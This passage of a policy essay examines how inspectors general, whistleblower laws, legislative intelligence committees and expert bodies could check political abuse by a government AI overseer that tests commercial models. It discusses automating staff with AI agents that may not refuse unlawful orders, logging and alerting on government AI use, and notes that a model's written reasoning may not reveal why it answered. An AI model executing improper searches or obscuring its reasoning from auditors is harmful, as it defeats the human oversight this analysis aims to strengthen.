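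Trump fired at least four more inspectors general over the following year. He fired Paul Martin, the inspector general for the foreign aid agency USAID, the day after Martin warned that staff cuts had undermined checks on $8.2 billion of unspent aid. René Rocque, acting inspector general at the Education Department, told Congress in May 2025 that the department was withholding documents and staff from her office. Trump replaced her less than two weeks later. These two cases look more like retaliation than the first 17 do, because each came so soon after a report the administration disliked.

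Eight of the 17 sued in *Storch v. Hegseth*. The government replied that the law lets a president remove inspectors general "at any time and with no preconditions", because the notice requirement comes in a separate sentence (as quoted in AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*). It also argued that the Constitution bars Congress from restricting the removals. Eric Soskin, a former inspector general for transportation, sided with the government, arguing that at-will removal is the constitutional default (Soskin 2025, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin*).

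On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate the eight fired inspectors general (Government Executive, *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides*, 2025). To be reinstated, they had to show harm that money could not repair. Reyes held that losing 30 days of work did not qualify, especially as Trump could reinstate them, send Congress the required letters and remove them again a month later.

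She then paused the case until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*, the FTC removal case. In July 2026 she restarted it and told both sides to prepare to ask for a ruling without a trial. The remaining dispute is mainly about back pay. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Storch v. Hegseth* showed no relief for the eight as of late July, 18 months after the emails.

### Why the notice rule failed

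Reyes compared what happened with what the law required. Lisa Cook had years left in her term at the Federal Reserve, and a judge kept her in her job. For an inspector general, the law requires only a letter to Congress 30 days before removal. On a salary of $200,000, 30 days' pay is about $16,000. If the court awards only that, taxpayers will pay less than $300,000 for the unlawful firings, even if all 17 inspectors general collect.

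The notice was also meant for Congress, which was not a party to the case. CBS News reported that senators had asked Trump for the missing reasons, and that Reyes noted they had received no response. The law did not stop the agencies from cutting off the inspectors' email and building access in the meantime.

A better rule would make a dismissal ineffective until 30 days after Congress receives the reasons. The inspector general would keep full access during that time, and if the agency cut it off, a judge would have to restore it within days. Thirty days is long enough to send Congress the evidence from an unfinished investigation, which may be what the president most wants to prevent. A court might strike down even that delay after *Slaughter*, so Congress could also require each office to deposit its working papers with a congressional committee every month. This would not restrict removal,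 and the committee would still have those papers if the inspector general were fired without notice.

*Congress's Anti-Removal Power in Action*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that Congress should protect officials by making it politically damaging to remove them. For example, the Senate could refuse to confirm successors until it received proper reasons for the removals. In 2025, however, it confirmed a new inspector general for Veterans Affairs while the former one was still suing to get the job back.

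### Money, staff and successors

Political pressure on inspectors general worked better when the administration targeted their shared funding. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency trains their staff, sets standards, investigates complaints against them and runs the website where they publish reports. In September 2025 the White House budget office told the council it would get no money for the coming year, although its account held more than $27 million.

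The council closed on 1 October. At least 15 inspectors' websites with whistleblower hotlines went offline, according to Nextgov's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025). The White House said inspectors general had become "corrupt, partisan" and had sometimes lied to the public. Grassley and Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate's spending committee, objected. After 48 days the budget office released $4.3 million, enough to last until the end of January. CREW reports that it has since paid out only a fraction of the council's money each quarter. By the end of May 2026 the council had committed less than $8.8 million, compared with $12.7 million at the same point a year earlier.

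House Republicans now want to abolish the council and give its work to the budget office. A committee approved their bill in the summer, but the full House had not scheduled a vote by late September (American Oversight, *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability*, 2026). They have a legitimate complaint, because the Government Accountability Office found that the council frequently missed requirements when its panel investigated inspectors general for misconduct (Newhouse, *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill*, 2026). The panel received 16,245 complaints in four and a half years and completed 15 investigation reports (GAO, *Inspectors General Integrity Committee*, 2026). But the budget office answers directly to the president, so moving the council's work there would give the president control over it.

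The average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department has lost 19 percent of its staff since the end of 2024, according to *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026). More than half of the inspector general posts that the president fills were vacant at the end of 2025. Several of the new inspectors general came from the administration, some from the agencies they now audit. The new inspector general of the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, told CREW in April 2026 that he would not investigate a matter that the secretary had decided not to pursue.

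### The Ukraine complaint

Intelligence staff have their own route for reporting abuse. They complain to the intelligence agencies' inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. The director of national intelligence then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees.

On 12 August 2019 an intelligence officer used this route to report that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, then a likely opponent in the next election. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent, and sent it to the acting director, Joseph Maguire, on 26 August. Maguire consulted the Justice Department, whose lawyers concluded that he did not have to forward the complaint because it concerned the president's diplomacy, not an intelligence activity under the director's authority. The statute's wording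 gave this reading some support, but the inspectors' council protested that it would discourage whistleblowers.

Maguire let the deadline pass. On 9 September Atkinson wrote to the committees that a complaint existed and that he could not send it, without revealing its contents. The letter was enough to start a public fight, and Congress received the complaint on 25 September, 23 days late. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020.

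On 3 April 2020 Trump told Congress that he would remove Atkinson in 30 days because he no longer had full confidence in him. He put Atkinson on leave immediately, so Atkinson could not use the notice period to finish his work. Trump said the next day that Atkinson had done a terrible job. Atkinson said he had lost his post for handling the complaint properly.

The channel worked because one official was willing to tell Congress that another was blocking it. Congress has since widened the definition of an urgent complaint and given the inspector general the final say on whether a complaint meets it. Two remaining gaps matter for AI. The complaint must concern an intelligence activity, and government lawyers could argue that testing a company's commercial model isn't one. The complaint must also pass through the director of national intelligence, so one about the Super Intelligence Force might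 have to go through Jay Clayton, who leads the force.

### Career staff who can refuse

Most abuses need an ordinary employee to run the search or change the score. As head of the IRS, Johnnie Walters could refuse to act on the White House's list of political opponents, but a junior tester has far less standing and depends on civil service law for protection.

As Furman (2026) explained in *Maurene Comey v. United States Department of Justice et al*, that law lets agencies remove most career employees "only for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service", after notice and a chance to reply. A manager who wants to punish a tester for refusing to alter a result therefore has to document some failing. The process takes weeks and creates a record. It also slows the dismissal of people who are bad at their jobs, which is the main complaint against it.

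Employees with the weakest protections are the easiest to remove. Seven former Environmental Protection Agency employees who signed a public statement of dissent say the agency picked them for dismissal because they had fewer protections than other signers (Wagner, 2026, *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations*). A new testing centre that hires engineers from industry will have many employees on probation, with similarly few protections.

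Schedule Policy/Career, a new job category for career staff who influence policy, lets agencies dismiss them at will, without the usual right of appeal. The administration issued the final rule in early 2026 and expected it to cover about 50,000 posts. Supporters argue that voters choose a president to change policy and that career staff should not be able to obstruct it. The rule forbids managers to hire or fire based on political loyalty, but an employee fired for that reason has no independent body to enforce the ban. An AI tester who helps set danger thresholds could easily fall into the category.

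The administration has also fired employees by citing the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution and ignoring civil service rules. In July 2025 it used this approach to fire Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor and the daughter of former FBI director James Comey. Judge Jesse Furman ruled in October 2026 that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded her back pay, according to Law360's *Maurene Comey Illegally Fired, Entitled To Pay, Judge Holds*. Another judge had ruled similarly that July in the case of Mary Comans, the chief financial officer of the federal disaster agency. He relied on an 1886 precedent that lets Congress protect lower-ranking officers from being fired.

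Neither ruling settles the question. In June, a full federal appeals court agreed to hear a challenge to such firings, a step that Wagner (2026), in *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*, described as unusual. Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026), in *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*, expect the issue to reach the Supreme Court soon. On 4 December, Wagner (2026), in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*, reported that a judge had allowed another challenge to proceed.

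### The bodies that hear staff complaints

A fired employee normally appeals to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Congress designed the board to be independent, but the president can now fire its members at will. Its two remaining members have ruled that they can't hear a case if the administration fired someone under Article II and can describe that person as an officer of the United States. Baker and colleagues add that the administration has moved the lawyers who draft the board's decisions into the new removable category. They argue that employees no longer get an impartial hearing there.

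Liz Oyer, the Justice Department's pardon attorney, lost her job in 2025 after she refused to recommend restoring the actor Mel Gibson's right to own a gun. She later called the Merit Systems Protection Board "a dead end" and sued in federal court (Wagner, 2026, *Former pardon atty calls MSPB ‘a dead end,’ sues for reinstatement*).

It is unclear whether fired employees can skip the board and go straight to court. Comans could, because the government cited only the Constitution for the firing, and the board's jurisdiction covers firings under the civil service statute. An administration could block that route by citing the statute as well. Some judges think employees should also be able to go to court because the board has lost the independence Congress intended. Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett have rejected that argument, reasoning that firing the board's members did not change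 the law that sends cases to it.

The Office of Special Counsel investigates retaliation against federal whistleblowers. Trump fired its head, Hampton Dellinger, in February 2025. Dellinger sued but dropped the case a month later, after an appeals court let the removal take effect. NSA employees can't use the office because the main whistleblower law excludes intelligence agencies. A separate ban on retaliation protects them, but they must rely on inspectors general and their own agencies to enforce it and generally can't sue.

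### Whistleblowers at frontier labs

Employees at the lab receiving an improper request would also see it. If an official asked for the accounts of everyone at an opposition campaign, someone at the lab would have to collect them.

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has barred labs from punishing safety staff for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers about a serious danger. The largest labs must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

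The California law protects only employees who work on the most serious safety risks. What they report must involve a possible catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, or a breach of SB 53 itself. The law therefore wouldn't cover a report that someone had handed a campaign's records to a federal official. California's general whistleblower law might protect an employee who reported this, but only if the employee reasonably believed that someone had broken a law.

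The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and it lets them go public if the authorities fail to act in time. The AI Office also has an anonymous reporting tool. But these protections and channels, too, mainly address wrongdoing by companies. US law protects employees of federal contractors who report an abuse of authority connected with a contract, but it excludes the intelligence agencies.

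Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, proposed protecting AI workers nationwide who report security flaws or public dangers. A law against political capture would also need to cover reports of improper requests from officials. It should let employees report to someone outside the president's control. California's attorney general could take most complaints but can't receive classified information, so complaints containing it would have to go to Congress.

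### What an inspector general for an AI overseer would need

No single American inspector general can now follow a decision through all the agencies involved. The NSA, the Commerce Department, the Treasury and Homeland Security each have their own, and the White House has none. If Clayton's group asked CAISSI for a file and passed it to the FTC, three offices would each see part of the exchange. Congress has dealt with this problem before by creating special inspectors general, such as the one that tracked reconstruction money in Afghanistan across several departments. A special inspector general for AI would need the following.

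**Clearances.** The inspector general and several deputies should hold the highest clearances before they start work, so that one dismissal doesn't leave the office unable to read its own files. The executive branch can still undermine this safeguard, because it grants and revokes clearances and courts rarely intervene.

The inspector general's office should have engineers who can repeat the overseer's tests. If the overseer scored one lab's model 75 and another's 58, the engineers could run the same questions again and see whether they get the same results. Auditors without that skill could only check that the paperwork was complete.

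The inspector general's office should receive a live copy of the raw access logs, not a summary that the overseer prepares. In 2005 an NSA employee with new access to intercepted communications searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend. A routine review of the search logs found the searches four days later. The NSA's inspector general described the case in a 2013 letter to Senator Grassley that listed 12 cases of deliberate misuse over a decade.

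Sampling can make the job manageable. Suppose staff open 10,000 files in a year and 50 of those are improper. A random sample of 300 has a 78 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of about 580 raises that to 95 percent. The auditor must still recognise the improper entry, so the log should record a reason for each search. If the live copy stops arriving, as happened with Homeland Security's databases, the system should alert Congress automatically.

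**A right to go to court.** An inspector general who can't get records from an agency can now do little except complain to Congress. A new law could let the office ask a judge to order access within seven days, and let it use its own lawyers, because the Justice Department would otherwise represent both sides. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court let a special prosecutor enforce a subpoena against the president, a precedent the office could cite if the government objected that one part of the executive can't sue another. The greater risk is that the president would fire the inspector general before the hearing, so the law should let the office's career deputy continue the case.

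### When software replaces the staff

These safeguards depend on people doing the work. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* repeats the group's warning about replacing officials who can refuse orders with AI systems that may not, and cites the South Korean commanders who refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis. It also points out that large bureaucracies have always limited leaders by being slow.

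An AI overseer is likely to automate early, because its staff know the technology and are too few for the number of models they have to test. Today a director who wanted the accounts of an opposition campaign might need an analyst to write the search, a database manager to run it and a lawyer to approve it. Any of them could refuse, or call the inspector general. With a capable AI agent, the director could type one sentence and get the results within hours, without involving any of these people.

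Automation could also make abuse easier to detect. Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they write out their reasoning and leave records that other AI systems can check. It proposes full logs of government AI use and automatic reports of suspicious behaviour to a court or congressional committee. Another idea is to train government AI to follow the law and not just its instructions. These measures would help more against a clumsy request that names opponents than against one that looks lawful, such as the search for everyone who analysed voter lists in October. A model's written reasoning also does not always reveal why it gave an answer.

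The overseer could preserve some chance that a person will refuse an improper search by requiring two career employees to approve any search of user records, whether a person or an AI agent runs it. Its AI agents could refuse to run searches without both approvals and report each attempt to the inspector general. The director should not be able to change the agents' instructions alone, because the director could then remove the instruction to refuse.

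## Oversight of secret work by the legislature

An inspector general can report an improper search but can't punish anyone for it. If the search is classified, the report goes to a small group of legislators, who are almost the only people outside the executive allowed to read it. Any further action depends on whether those legislators are willing to confront the president.

Most oversight starts with a complaint. A company that a regulator treats unfairly usually notices and hires a lawyer, but people whose records an intelligence agency has secretly searched don't know they have a reason to complain. A lab knows how long the NSA has held its model, but not how long rival labs waited or how their models scored, and an official who told the lab could be committing a crime. Legislators don't know much more, because they learn about secret work mainly from the agency that does it.

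### What the Church Committee found

For almost 30 years after Congress created the CIA in 1947, a few senior members of other committees supervised it informally. In 1955 Senator Mike Mansfield proposed a permanent intelligence committee, with 35 cosponsors from both parties. A government commission recommended a permanent watchdog group that June, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Creates the Select Committee on Intelligence*. The Senate rejected Mansfield's plan in 1956. Senator Leverett Saltonstall, who had helped set up the informal system, explained that there were things about the CIA he would rather not know.

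In December 1974 the New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on opponents of the Vietnam War inside the United States. A month later the Senate voted 82 to 4 to investigate the intelligence agencies, according to the Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021). The committee, led by the Idaho Democrat Frank Church, found that FBI headquarters had built up more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files. The CIA had opened and photographed nearly 250,000 letters over 20 years, and the NSA had collected millions of private telegrams.

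Presidents of both parties had also used the FBI against politicians and critics. The Church Committee's *Political Abuse of Intelligence Information* gives these examples, among others:

- In 1940 the FBI filed the names of people who had sent critical telegrams to Franklin Roosevelt's White House.
- In the last days of the 1964 campaign, an aide to Lyndon Johnson asked the FBI to check its files on everyone in the Senate office of Barry Goldwater, Johnson's opponent. The FBI reported on two of them.
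- In the last two weeks of the 1968 campaign, the FBI followed Anna Chennault, a prominent Republican, and checked the telephone records of Spiro Agnew, the Republican candidate for vice president.
- In 1967 seven senators criticised the bombing of North Vietnam, and the White House obtained a memo of what the FBI had on each of them.
- Richard Nixon's aides asked for a check on the CBS reporter Daniel Schorr. When agents revealed the inquiry by interviewing people, the White House falsely claimed that it was considering Schorr for a job.

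Many of these requests needed only a "name check", a search of files the FBI already had. Agents did nothing to verify the old allegations they found, so a years-old rumour could reach the president's staff. An AI overseer that kept every transcript a lab sent it could answer a similar request in seconds.

One former assistant director, Thomas Bishop, testified that even a law against such requests "wouldn't have made a bit of difference" if the request came from the president. Another official, Cartha DeLoach, said he never asked the White House what it did with the material. But when an aide told him that Johnson wanted no record of one request, DeLoach made a record anyway, and the committee could read it eight years later.

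The Church Committee concluded that the FBI had served whichever party was in power, mainly to protect the bureau's own position. Nixon had already resigned, so neither party had to defend a sitting president from the worst of the findings. Both facts probably made it easier for senators to support the investigation.

### The permanent committees and the surveillance court

The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. In 1978 Congress set up the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret court that later approved the FBI's wiretaps of Carter Page. Boise State University's *Curtailment of the National Security State* (2019) gives the Church Committee much of the credit for making surveillance of citizens, which had been routine and illegal, an exception that needs legal permission.

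The committees have four main tools:

- **Access.** Members may read classified material because voters elected them, while their staff need security clearances. They work in guarded rooms.
- **Notice.** Agencies must keep the committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including illegal ones. For the most sensitive covert operations, the president may tell only eight congressional leaders, four from each party.
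- **Money.** Agencies may spend money on intelligence only if Congress has authorised it, so the committees can refuse to fund a programme or attach conditions.
- **Closed hearings.** Officials can answer in detail without giving secrets to foreign governments.

A member of Congress who spends months checking an agency's search logs for closed hearings can't tell voters about it, and may embarrass a president from the same party. Starr (2026) points out in *Guardrails for Democracy* that the constitution's framers expected ambitious legislators to resist the president and did not foresee a Congress that would give up its own power. Three disputes show when members resist and when they don't.

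### The CIA and the torture inquiry

In 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects under President George W. Bush. The CIA insisted that Senate staff read its documents in a building and on a network that it controlled, but agreed not to access the staff's part of the network. It gave them more than six million pages.

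Staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee found an internal CIA review that supported criticisms the agency was disputing. The CIA suspected that they had gained access to it through a security fault. In January 2014 the agency searched the staff's files and some of their emails, and one of its lawyers asked the Justice Department to consider whether the staff had committed a crime.

The committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, disclosed the search in a Senate speech that March. The CIA's director, John Brennan, denied that the agency had hacked the Senate. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly entered the staff's files, and that the complaint to prosecutors was based on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody, and a review panel recommended no discipline, partly because the two sides had never agreed on clear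 rules for the network.

The committee could still defend itself, because the Constitution protects senators from prosecution for what they say in the chamber. It voted 11 to 3 to make its summary public and released more than 500 pages after eight months of argument over what to black out. It also helped that Feinstein, a Democrat, was investigating a Republican president's policy, so she could fight a Democratic president's CIA director without attacking that president's own record.

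The committee's weak point was the network, because an agency that owns the computers can see what the people investigating it are reading and whom they are writing to. The inquiry also depended on who controlled the Senate. Republicans took control a month after the summary came out, and the new chair asked the executive branch to return its copies of the full report.

### The House committee's split in 2018

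Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee believed that the FBI had misled the surveillance court about Carter Page, and their staff wrote a four-page memo about it. The chairman, Devin Nunes, had served on Trump's transition team. The Justice Department had let only one member from each party, with a few staff, read the surveillance applications, so most of the members who voted on the memo had not seen the evidence behind it.

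On 29 January 2018 the committee voted along party lines to publish the Republicans' memo, using a House rule that no committee had used before. The same day, it refused to publish the Democrats' rebuttal. The Justice Department had warned that releasing the memo without a review would be "extraordinarily reckless". Trump approved the release within four days. The committee later voted to release the Democrats' memo too, but Trump first demanded changes, and it was published 22 days after the Republican one.

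The inspector general's 2019 review supported the Republicans' main complaint, that the FBI had left out important facts, and contradicted the Democrats' claim that it had not. The Republicans had found a real problem, but they presented it in a way that half the country had good reason to distrust.

The publication rule failed because it required only a majority vote. The president's allies could release secret material that helped him and withhold the other party's reply. The rule would have worked better if a vote to publish one party's account had also released the other's.

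### The British committee's choice of chair in 2020

The British prime minister nominates the nine members of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, after consulting the leader of the opposition, and Parliament appoints them. The prime minister also picked the chair until a 2013 law gave that choice to the members.

In July 2020 Boris Johnson wanted Chris Grayling, a former minister, to chair the UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. Conservatives held five of the nine seats, which should have been enough to elect him. But Julian Lewis, another Conservative member, stood against Grayling and won by five votes to four with the support of the opposition members. The party expelled Lewis from its parliamentary group the same day. He remained chair, because a prime minister can't remove a member of the committee without a vote in Parliament.

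Six days later the committee published a report on Russian interference in British politics. The previous committee had sent it to Johnson in October 2019, but he had not cleared it for release before the December election. In it, the previous committee criticised the government for not trying to find out whether Russia had interfered in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union.

The rule on choosing a chair protected the committee, but only because one Conservative was willing to defy the party. The rules on nominations and publication protected it much less. Johnson took seven months after the election to set up a new committee, and until then nobody could publish the report. A law for an AI committee could prevent this by letting the old members stay until their successors take office.

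### Expert bodies in Germany and the United States

Legislators have little time to review secret files and strong reasons to think about the next election. Some countries therefore add a body of experts with the same access to those files.

Germany created an independent body to oversee its foreign intelligence service, the BND, because its highest court required it. The BND searches international communications for terms it selects. Foreign journalists and the campaign group Reporters Without Borders challenged this, and the Federal Constitutional Court ruled for them in May 2020. It held that the German constitution also protects foreigners abroad from the BND. People under secret surveillance can rarely go to court themselves, so someone independent has to check the surveillance for them. The judges required a court-like body whose decisions bind the BND, and inspectors who could examine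 its work at random. They also held that the BND must not be able to withhold files from these overseers just because the information came from a foreign partner.

The Independent Control Council started work in January 2022. Its judges examine the main kinds of surveillance order before they take effect and can block them. Its inspectors check samples of what the BND does afterwards. If the BND rejects an inspector's objection, the dispute goes to the chancellor's office and then, if necessary, to the judges for a binding decision. But the council rules only on whether surveillance is lawful, so it can't object to a lawful operation that happens to suit the government.

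The American Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has similar access but can only advise. Congress set it up in response to the commission on the 2001 terrorist attacks and made it an independent body in 2007.

| | German council | US board |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Six senior judges, supported by inspectors | Five, with no more than three from one party |
| Who chooses them | Parliament's intelligence committee | The president, with Senate approval |
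| Term | 12 years, with no second term | Six years, renewable |
| Can it block surveillance? | Yes | No |

Advice can still matter. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the NSA's bulk collection of American telephone records had no proper legal basis, and that the programme had made no concrete difference in any terrorism investigation the board examined. Congress ended it the next year.

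On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump returned to office, an official emailed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, two Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, telling them to resign within two days or lose their posts. Trump had nominated both in his first term. Both refused to resign, and the White House dismissed them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reported that the administration also fired the third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin, who did not sue. One Republican remained, two members short of a quorum. Without a quorum, the board could not open or close projects, though its staff could continue work it had already approved, The Record reported.

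The law doesn't say when a president may remove a board member. LeBlanc and Felten argued that it implicitly protects members, according to MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025). They pointed out that in 2007 Congress gave members fixed, staggered terms and deleted a line saying that they served at the president's "pleasure". The government replied that Congress would have written such a protection clearly if it had wanted one. Judge Reggie Walton agreed with the members in May 2025 and ordered their return. Six weeks later the D.C. Circuit suspended his order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), and it later paused the case to wait for the Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter*.

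The appeal was still undecided on 13 November 2026, when James (2026) argued in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that it could affect other agencies. The case is relevant to AI oversight because the privacy board investigates and advises but gives no orders, and *Slaughter* left Congress some room to protect such bodies. In October, the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal from Gwynne Wilcox, the member Trump fired from the labour relations board (Law360, *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter*). That agency decides cases, so her defeat doesn't settle the question for an advisory one.

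Even if the two members won in court, the board would still lack a quorum. Felten's term ended in January 2025, and the extra year he could have stayed on has also passed. LeBlanc could return until January 2028, but LeBlanc and one Republican would be one member short. Members of Congress who object have few options. Senator Ron Wyden and ten colleagues filed a brief supporting the two members (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden Leads 11 Members of Congress Urging Appeals Court to Uphold Independence*, 2025), but none of them controlled a committee that could have summoned the officials responsible.

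### Rights that don't depend on the majority

When the president's party controls a committee, the chair can decline to call witnesses, request documents or publish anything. Opposition members, who have the most reason to look for political abuse, then lack the power to do so.

Germany's constitution lets a quarter of the members of its parliament, the Bundestag, force an inquiry. This safeguard can fail when the governing coalition is so large that the opposition holds less than a quarter of the seats. After the 2013 election the opposition had 127 of 631 seats, about 20 percent. The governing parties changed the Bundestag's rules so that 120 members could force an inquiry during that term. In 2016 the constitutional court held that they had not been obliged to do so, which meant the opposition's power depended on the governing parties' willingness to grant it.

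A committee of eight, two of them from the opposition, did investigate NSA surveillance in those years. A quarter of such a committee can demand evidence, so the two together asked for the list of search terms the NSA had given the BND. The government refused, and the court accepted that handing over the list could damage cooperation with the Americans. The right to start an inquiry is much less useful if the government can withhold the main document.

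The Bundestag elects members of its regular intelligence committee by majority vote. In 2025 it rejected the nominees of two opposition parties, the far-right AfD and the Left. There are serious worries about giving secrets to some politicians, particularly those with ties to Moscow. But if a majority can exclude whole parties from overseeing secret work, it can also exclude the party it most wants to monitor.

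American law has a weaker version of the German right. A 1928 statute lets any seven members of the House's main oversight committee, or five of the Senate's, demand information from an agency. A federal appeals court held in 2020 that House members could sue to enforce it. The members dropped their case in 2023 before the Supreme Court heard it, and the justices then vacated the ruling. The statute doesn't give this right to members of the intelligence committees.

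A law on AI oversight could give the committee's senior member from each party the same documents on the same day, and let any third of the committee start an inquiry. If the majority published its account of a classified matter, the minority could publish a reply of equal length after the same security review. The opposition might use these powers to harass a well-run overseer, so the law could limit each side to two inquiries a year. The law should not let a single member publish secrets.

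### Logs, alerts and audits of government AI

Several congressional committees split the job of supervising American AI oversight. The intelligence committees follow the NSA, other committees supervise the Commerce Department and Homeland Security, and White House staff rarely testify before any of them. The duty to notify Congress covers only intelligence activities, so, like the whistleblower rules, it leaves a gap for commercial models. Congress could close that gap by requiring notice to both parties' leaders whenever an overseer restricts a model or asks a lab for user records.

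Forethought proposes logging government AI use and treating the logs as federal records, which officials may not simply delete. Government contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data, so without an agency log there may be no record at all. Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in the latest federal inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026). The inventory leaves out the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon, so Congress can see less of this activity than the figures suggest. Caputo also proposes keeping a file on each AI system that records its purpose, its test results and every version change. A committee would need such a file to make sense of a log, because the same instruction can produce different results after an update.

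The automatic alerts that Forethought proposes could send a committee more false alarms than it can review. Suppose an overseer's staff and AI agents run 200,000 searches a month, five of which are abusive. Software that catches four of the five and wrongly flags 1 percent of the legitimate searches would send four real alerts and about 2,000 false ones. A committee with three cleared staff would soon stop reading them. If the software wrongly flagged only 0.01 percent, there would be about 20 false alerts, and about one in six alerts would be real.

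The simplest way to get closer to that figure is to have software flag a few specific things, such as a search of user records that names a candidate, a party employee or a journalist. This would miss an official who searches for everyone who analysed voter lists in October, so the software should also flag searches that return many people from one organisation. The list of protected names would itself be sensitive, so someone outside the overseer should keep it.

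Who receives the alerts matters as much as the software. A committee chair from the president's party could ignore them, so they should go to the senior members of both parties at once. The surveillance court's judges stay when an election changes the majority, but they rule on cases brought to them and don't investigate, so a copy held by the court would be useful mainly as proof that the alert existed.

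The Government Accountability Office could do more of the investigating. Only Congress can remove its head, who serves a 15-year term. The office also gives requests from a committee's senior minority member the same priority as requests from the chair, so the minority can start an audit without the majority's permission.

The main problem for the Government Accountability Office (GAO) is getting access to records. In 1974 a House committee asked GAO to examine the FBI's domestic intelligence work. The attorney general denied it proper access to the files, and GAO warned Congress that it could not guarantee its findings were complete. GAO can now sue for many agency records, but not for those about activities the president designates as foreign intelligence. A president could try to apply that label to the NSA's model tests. Giving GAO more money and engineers, as Forethought suggests, would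 achieve little unless Congress also changed the law so that the exemption no longer covered tests of commercial models or searches of their users' records.

### Requiring Congress to approve deployments

Logs and audits reveal abuse only after it has happened. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress ban certain kinds of AI in sensitive government work, such as criminal investigations and domestic intelligence, unless it has approved the particular system by law. The president would describe to Congress the system, its safeguards, who may use it and for what. Congress would negotiate changes and then vote. Officials who deliberately used an unapproved system, and companies that knowingly helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

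The argument is that the Senate confirms department heads because they direct thousands of employees who have consciences of their own. If one AI system did a department's work and always obeyed, its design would matter at least as much as the choice of department head. LawAI's example is a system that combines purchased data, security camera footage, intelligence and mortgage applications to identify possible crimes. It would probably find thousands, and a government could use it against its opponents and ignore its friends.

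By default, nobody may use the system if Congress is too divided to approve it. Under current Senate rules, most bills need 60 votes to proceed, so the president's party would usually need some votes from the opposition. This protects against a partisan surveillance system, but it could also block a useful one for years. LawAI concedes that Congress is gridlocked and short of expertise, but argues that leaving these choices to the executive alone would be worse.

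The exemption for testing is harder to get right. The government must be able to build a system before Congress can judge it, so the plan would allow testing and development without a vote. But most of what an AI overseer does could be called testing. An official might run a "pilot" search on a rival campaign's real accounts, so the exemption should cover only invented records, or real ones used with their owners' consent. Updates cause a similar problem, because labs replace their models within months. Congress could approve routine repairs in advance but require a new vote on any update that gives the system a new use or access to new records.

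Congressional approval makes sense for a few powerful uses, such as an AI agent that searches the records of a lab's customers. It would be far too slow for individual model tests, where a published threshold and a deadline would protect labs better.

### What a committee could check without engineers

Suppose the NSA holds one lab's model for 30 days and a rival's for nine, and the first lab's founder has paid for opposition advertising. A committee staffed by lawyers and former intelligence officers could establish much of what happened, but not whether the delay was justified.

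| Question | Without engineers | With engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Did officials treat the labs alike? | Compare dates, letters and written reasons | Run the same tests on both models |
| Was the score correct? | Read the reported score | Repeat a sample of the questions |
| Is the access log complete? | Look for missing names, times and reasons | Compare it with the servers' own records |
| Was a flagged search improper? | Question the person who ran it | Reconstruct what the search returned |

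The checks in the middle column are worth making. If the NSA wrote its reasons after the lab complained, or an official met with the White House on the day the test began, a lawyer can spot it as well as an engineer can. But a careful official would leave no such signs. He would choose harder questions for the model he wanted to delay, and only someone who understands the test could catch that.

LawAI proposes giving Congress an AI research office, partly to replace the technology office that Congress closed in 1995. The office would have separate staff for the majority and the minority, plus some shared experts. The majority would get more money, with guarantees for the minority. The separate teams might produce rival technical memos, as the House committee's two sides produced rival legal memos in 2018. Having the shared experts run each test once and give both teams the raw results would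 at least limit the argument to what the results mean.

The office would need its own secure computers as well. If its engineers had to repeat the NSA's tests on the NSA's machines, the agency could see which results they doubted before they told the committee.

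## Placing oversight outside government or dividing it among several bodies

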